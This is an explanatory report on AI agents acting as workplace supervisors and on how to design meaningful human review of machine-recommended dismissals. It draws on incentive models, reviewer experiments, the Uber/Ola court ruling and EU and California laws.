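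Felix Carson, another employee quoted in the press, was much less comfortable. He agreed that Luna was lenient and that a human would have dismissed the worker sooner, but he found having an AI boss disgusting and said he worked there because he needed a job. He hoped AI managers would not spread.

In Stockholm, the baristas mocked Mona's mistakes. Kajetan Grzelczak, whom Mona had hired, told the news agency AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit" (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*). He displayed her unnecessary purchases to customers on shelves he called a "wall of shame". Few employees would risk doing that to a human manager. The baristas seem to have felt little evaluation apprehension towards Mona, although they may also have known that the lab would enjoy the joke.

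Everyone at the two businesses knew they were part of an experiment and had a human employer to turn to. The Manitoba study had a comparison group with a human in charge, but Andon Labs did not open a similar shop with a human manager. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lateness was due to Luna and how much to one unreliable employee, who accounts for 17 of the 27 late arrivals if the two counts cover the same period. A human manager might also have struggled to sell candles and art books at that address.

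Two businesses with a handful of employees show that an AI agent can hire people, schedule them and go months without enforcing its own rules, but they are too small a sample to show how often that would happen elsewhere. Petersson doubts that the leniency will last, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly.

The dismissed worker's account is also missing, as the worker did not answer a request for comment. Journalists agreed with Andon Labs not to reveal the worker's identity. Only the worker could say whether the formal conversations felt like warnings, and whether Luna's friendly replies made them seem less serious.

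## How to design human review of a machine supervisor

Staff at Andon Labs had to approve Luna's recommendation before the worker lost the job. Laws on machine supervisors mostly rely on a similar human check. This check protects workers only if the reviewer has a reason to read the file.

### Why a better machine can get less scrutiny

Suppose software recommends dismissals and a reviewer has to sign them. She counts the time and tedium of checking a case properly as a loss of 2. If she signs an unjustified dismissal, she loses 50, perhaps from her bonus. When the software is wrong in 10% of cases, she loses 5 on average by signing without checking, so she checks. When it is wrong in only 2%, she loses 1 on average, so she doesn't check. She checks only if the error rate is above 4%, because 4% of 50 is 2.

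More accurate software can therefore lead to more unjustified dismissals. If her checks catch every error, none of the first program's mistakes gets through. She doesn't check the second program's decisions, so all of its mistakes get through, in 2 of every 100 cases. Skipping these checks benefits her but harms the workers. If an unjustified dismissal costs a worker 1,000, each check would cost her 2 and save workers 20 on average.

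The employer can make checking worthwhile again by adding known errors to 3% of the reviewer's cases and applying the same penalty when she misses one. About 5% of her cases then contain an error, so signing without checking carries an expected penalty of 2.5. The employer knows which cases are tests and cancels them before anyone loses a job.

So far the example assumes that every unjustified dismissal comes to light, but many dismissed workers never complain. If only one in five mistakes came to light, a careless reviewer would lose just 1 per case even with the 10% program, and she wouldn't check. Hiring has the same problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a hiring example in which one outcome is how well the people hired later perform, but rejected applicants leave no such record. An employer always knows when a reviewer has missed a test error.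 With the 2% program and one mistake in five coming to light, test errors in about 3.6% of cases would be enough to make her check.

A real reviewer can also skim. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to look. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error later takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time. A reviewer who weighs these times should stop checking when the error rate falls below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that rate, she lets through errors in 0.85% of cases whatever the machine's exact error rate, because she spends less time looking when the machine improves.

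That reviewer counts the full 600 minutes, even if other people lose them. If she feels only a tenth of that loss, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%, so she would sign everything from a machine that is wrong in one case out of eleven.

Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes very expensive as machines improve. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes this problem, which the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. If the employer pays a reward for every case that ends in the right decision, checking the 2% program changes the outcome in 2 cases out of 100, so the reward must be 100 per case to justify a check that costs the reviewer 2. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward must be 2,000 per case, and the employer would pay nearly all of these rewards for decisions that the software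 got right anyway.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem, although the cost rises more slowly under some rules than others. Random spot checks don't solve it, because they still reward accuracy on ordinary cases, but a bonus for catching planted errors does. If errors are planted in 3% of cases, a bonus of 67 for each one caught makes a check that costs the reviewer 2 worthwhile. The employer pays about 2 per case on average, however good the software is.

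*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) starts from a similar model, in which people may follow an AI even when their own judgement is more likely to be right, because overriding it takes effort. It proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently of the AI. However, such a bonus could also encourage people to rely on themselves when the AI is more likely to be right.

### Recruiters with a good or a bad AI

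In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people are less attentive when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, which averaged $40.25, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

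Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The instructions stated their AI's accuracy. The recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

The table covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures for the AI groups adjust for differences between recruiters.

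| AI | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The clearest difference was in how long recruiters spent on each application. Those with the 75% AI took about 11 seconds longer than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent almost as long as those with no AI. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a visibly flawed AI makes people more careful than that a good AI makes them careless.

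The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups made correct decisions about equally often (p = 0.52). The 75% group did better only on the accuracy score, which also reflects recruiters' confidence in each decision, and that difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done better by accepting everything it recommended. According to the published averages, they went against the AI on about 26 of every 100 applications and made 74 correct decisions. These figures suggest that they corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes and added about 18 of their own. The counts are rough, and the same calculation for the 75% accurate AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes, which seems implausible.

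Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", so recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the percentages. He is more optimistic that the results on time and effort would replicate. He quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, where Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the table they did slightly better, although the difference was not significant.

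Collins concludes that people should not do simple prediction tasks like this one. Dismissals are different because the software's data may lack much of what matters. An attendance log can list 17 late arrivals and omit that a manager excused them. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had little outside knowledge to add, so the experiment probably understates what a well-informed reviewer could contribute.

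### Newer experiments on reviewers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people made less effort when an AI gave a confident prediction. But they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost no benefit.

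Sorting cases this way would be risky for dismissals, because software can report very high confidence in a decision about a worker even when it has no data on that worker's circumstances. An employer could still sort cases this way to decide which get two hours of a reviewer's time and which get half an hour.

Better displays may help less than reviewers think. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual display of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An employer who measured only speed and confidence would wrongly conclude that the new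 interface had made its reviews more accurate.

A company could also use a second AI as the reviewer. Lijo tested one on short business briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine figures to check. When given the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer tended to check either every figure or none, switching near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and the share of briefs with an undetected wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The test used one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave. But it suggests that an AI reviewer can also check too little if the company exaggerates the first machine's reliability.

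### How a court recognised a token review

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how software had made decisions about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to this information when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, so Uber had a reason to argue that humans had been involved.

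Uber claimed that at least one member of its Kraków risk team had investigated by hand every case its software flagged as possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber could not withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information requests from three of the four drivers. The law firm concludes that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

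The company therefore had to show what its reviewers did, not just that it had a team in Kraków. One useful piece of evidence would be how often reviewers overturn the software. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers approve 1,000 in a row. Careful reviewers would have overturned about 20, so these reviewers were almost certainly not checking properly. With only 100 cases, careful reviewers would find no errors about 13% of the time, so approving all 100 would prove little.

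The drivers' lawyer said a lower court's 2021 ruling in the Ola case was the first, to his knowledge, to find workers subject to automated decisions under the GDPR, as UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reports. On appeal, the drivers' requests covered their "fraud probability score", their earning profile and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator. The appeal court also treated fraud scores and automatic ride allocation as automated decisions. A reviewer who signs only the final dismissal may never examine the score that led to it.

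### What the law requires of the reviewer

Four laws deal with this kind of review. Only the GDPR already applies in full.

| Law | Whom it protects | When it applies | What it requires of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People significantly affected by decisions that software makes alone | Since May 2018 | Someone at the company must intervene on request, and the person can state their view and contest the decision |
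| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital labour platforms | Countries must adopt it by 2 December 2026 | A human must decide on suspensions and terminations, and reviewers need competence, training and authority to override the software |
| EU AI Act | Workers and applicants assessed by high-risk AI systems | Employment duties from 2 December 2027 | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support, and must be able to disregard or stop the system |
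| California SB 947 | Employees in California | From 1 July 2027 | A human must corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that relies primarily on software |

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the company must provide the safeguards in the table. The article doesn't state how long a reviewer should spend or what she should read, which is partly why the Amsterdam court had to decide whether Uber's reviews were real.

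The Platform Work Directive is more specific. A platform must give a worker written reasons for suspending or closing their account, no later than the day this takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. It must also protect the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. The earlier example left out this risk of punishment. A reviewer who expects her boss to punish her for overruling the software will approve its decisions even if checking them takes no effort. But the directive covers digital labour platforms, so it would not help an office worker whose employer uses similar software.

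The AI Act covers a wider range of employers. It classes AI systems used for hiring, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and some kinds of task allocation as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Employers must assign suitable people to oversee the systems and tell workers before putting one into use. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027.

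California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" and "overly broad restrictions", according to HR Dive. He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first such law in the country.

Under the text of *SB 947* reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, for instance from personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the human can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it for that decision. The worker must receive a notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and naming a contact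 person. Workers can also ask for a description of their own data.

These rules have two weaknesses. The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might claim that the software was one factor among several. It also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that the software used. A reviewer could confirm that the log shows 17 late arrivals without finding out whether anybody had excused them.

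The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour, skipping it saves $80, so an employer who cared only about this penalty would skip the review unless the chance of having to pay exceeded 16%. But lawsuits can add damages and legal fees. Violations are also easier to prove because, in a case about the human review, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system.

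### Test cases

Planted errors have the strongest theoretical support of the remedies. The evidence from Yin and colleagues is a proof and simulations that assume reviewers know how common the tests are and respond rationally. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters looked longer when they knew the AI made more mistakes, and test errors could produce the same alertness without requiring the employer to use a worse machine. But these recruiters were choosing applicants, and people who review dismissals might react differently.

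Tests with planted errors also measure what share of errors reviewers catch. If a platform plants 30 errors among 1,000 cases and its reviewers catch 24, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 92%. The rate at which reviewers overturn decisions can't be used to calculate this, because nobody knows how many real cases contained errors.

Test cases should include sound recommendations as well as errors. If the company penalises only missed errors, a reviewer can avoid every penalty by rejecting every dismissal the AI recommends without reading it. The tests also have to look like real cases. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that somebody later corrected, since a reviewer can recognise these only by checking the case.

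The main drawbacks of tests are that the reviewer spends time on invented cases and that a test may get out. If she interviews colleagues about a fictitious charge against a real person, she could start a rumour, so tests are safer with anonymised files. Tests are also useless to a small employer. At a rate of 3%, a shop that considers two dismissals a year would plant one error about every 17 years. With so few cases, it can have somebody investigate each one from the beginning.

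### Time and the power to overrule

Making checks easier has the same effect on the reviewer's choice as raising the penalty. If the software links every alleged late arrival to the clock record and the messages sent that morning, the effort of a check might fall from 2 to 1. She would then check until the error rate fell below 2%, rather than 4%. This is mostly reasoning from the model, and the study of the new interface for AI agents suggests that easier checks don't always catch more errors.

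Reviewers also need protected time. If a manager has a quota of 60 cases an hour, spending an extra minute on one puts her a case behind, which deters her far more than boredom does. Approving a decision should also take as much effort as overruling it. If she can approve a dismissal with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it, the form encourages her to agree. An employer could ask for a two-sentence explanation in both cases.

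Human review is pointless if the reviewer can't overrule the machine, but overruling it can make decisions worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites Hoffman and colleagues' (2018) study of 15 service-sector firms, in which managers who made more exceptions made worse hires on average. This is a correlation, and the managers might have differed in other ways. But it fits the Dell'Acqua experiment, where recruiters with the 85% AI introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

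Human judgement doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

The power to overrule the software is most valuable when the reviewer has information the software lacks. An employer could therefore require her to hear the worker's side before seeing the software's recommendation. This would make her first opinion more independent, but it would take much longer than reading a score.

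### A named manager

Making one named manager responsible for each decision should make her feel more responsible for any harm it causes. The evidence is indirect. In the ALEX-3 experiment, some managers took less responsibility for drafts by an AI "employee" and caught fewer errors in them. A clear rule that the manager is responsible might counteract this, but the experiment did not test one.

Personal responsibility may also have little effect on its own. Each of Dell'Acqua's recruiters made decisions alone and had a personal bonus for accuracy, yet the quality of the AI still affected how long they looked.

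The person named as responsible should have enough control to prevent the harm, or she will become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the people who configured the software. This could be the manager who signs a single dismissal, but for a delivery target that makes drivers speed, it should be whoever sets the target. However, managers who fear blame may avoid justified dismissals, leaving colleagues to do the work of somebody who rarely turns up.

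### Reasons, refusal and appeal

Giving workers reasons makes hidden mistakes easier to find, because workers often know at once when a claim about them is false. In the earlier example, the software is wrong in 10% of cases. If one mistake in five comes to light, a reviewer who doesn't check loses 1 per case on average. If specific reasons help workers expose four in five, she loses 4 and has a reason to check. This argument rests on logic alone, without direct evidence, and it depends on how specific the reasons are. A worker can dispute "late on 3, 9 and 14 June" but can do little to dispute "low reliability score".

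Reasons can also mislead the reviewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that an interface can make unsupported reasons appear authoritative. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision, so the employer should attach the underlying records to each one. Workers who learn from detailed reasons exactly what the software measures may concentrate on that and neglect the rest of their work.

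In an experiment reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were more likely to choose a process with a right to appeal, and this effect stayed about the same when the AI made more errors, so they seem to value an appeal for more than its chance of correcting a mistake. Human involvement mattered more to them than an appeal. They were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process when a human decided after the AI's suggestions than when the AI decided alone.

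These are preferences, so they don't show that appeals catch errors. They also give employers a reason to advertise human involvement even if the human does nothing. Wikipedia provides better evidence that complaints can work. Complaints there led developers to improve ClueBot, although Wikipedia's volunteers had more influence than most employees do.

A worker who loses her income when she is dismissed may be unable to wait for an appeal. The company could solve this by suspending the dismissal until someone has heard the appeal, though it would then pay some people it was right to dismiss. The person who signed the dismissal should not hear the appeal, because reversing the decision would mean admitting their own mistake.

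A right to refuse matters most when an order would harm someone else. The driver in the earlier delivery example obeyed the app only because it could cut off his income, so a right to refuse without penalty would be enough to stop him from obeying, provided he believed the promise. Nearly half of the Manitoba volunteers obeyed the robot to the end despite having permission to leave, so a sentence in a handbook will probably not be enough. A "refuse as unsafe" button that pauses the deadline and appears on the same screen as the order might work better, because the driver wouldn't have to argue with anyone.

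Some workers would misuse such a button to avoid work they dislike. The employer could limit it to unlawful or dangerous orders and review refusals afterwards. The employer should penalise only deliberate misuse, because a driver who fears punishment for an honest mistake about safety will go back to obeying the machine.

### Less humanlike design

Removing a supervisor's human name, voice or first-person manner is easy, but the experimental evidence that it helps is mixed. Human likeness made people follow an AI further in the volunteering experiment but not in the salary experiments, and the ALEX-3 label had no significant average effect on reviewers. An employer might still prefer "the scheduling software" to "Alex", because workers then know they have to look for a person if they want to complain.
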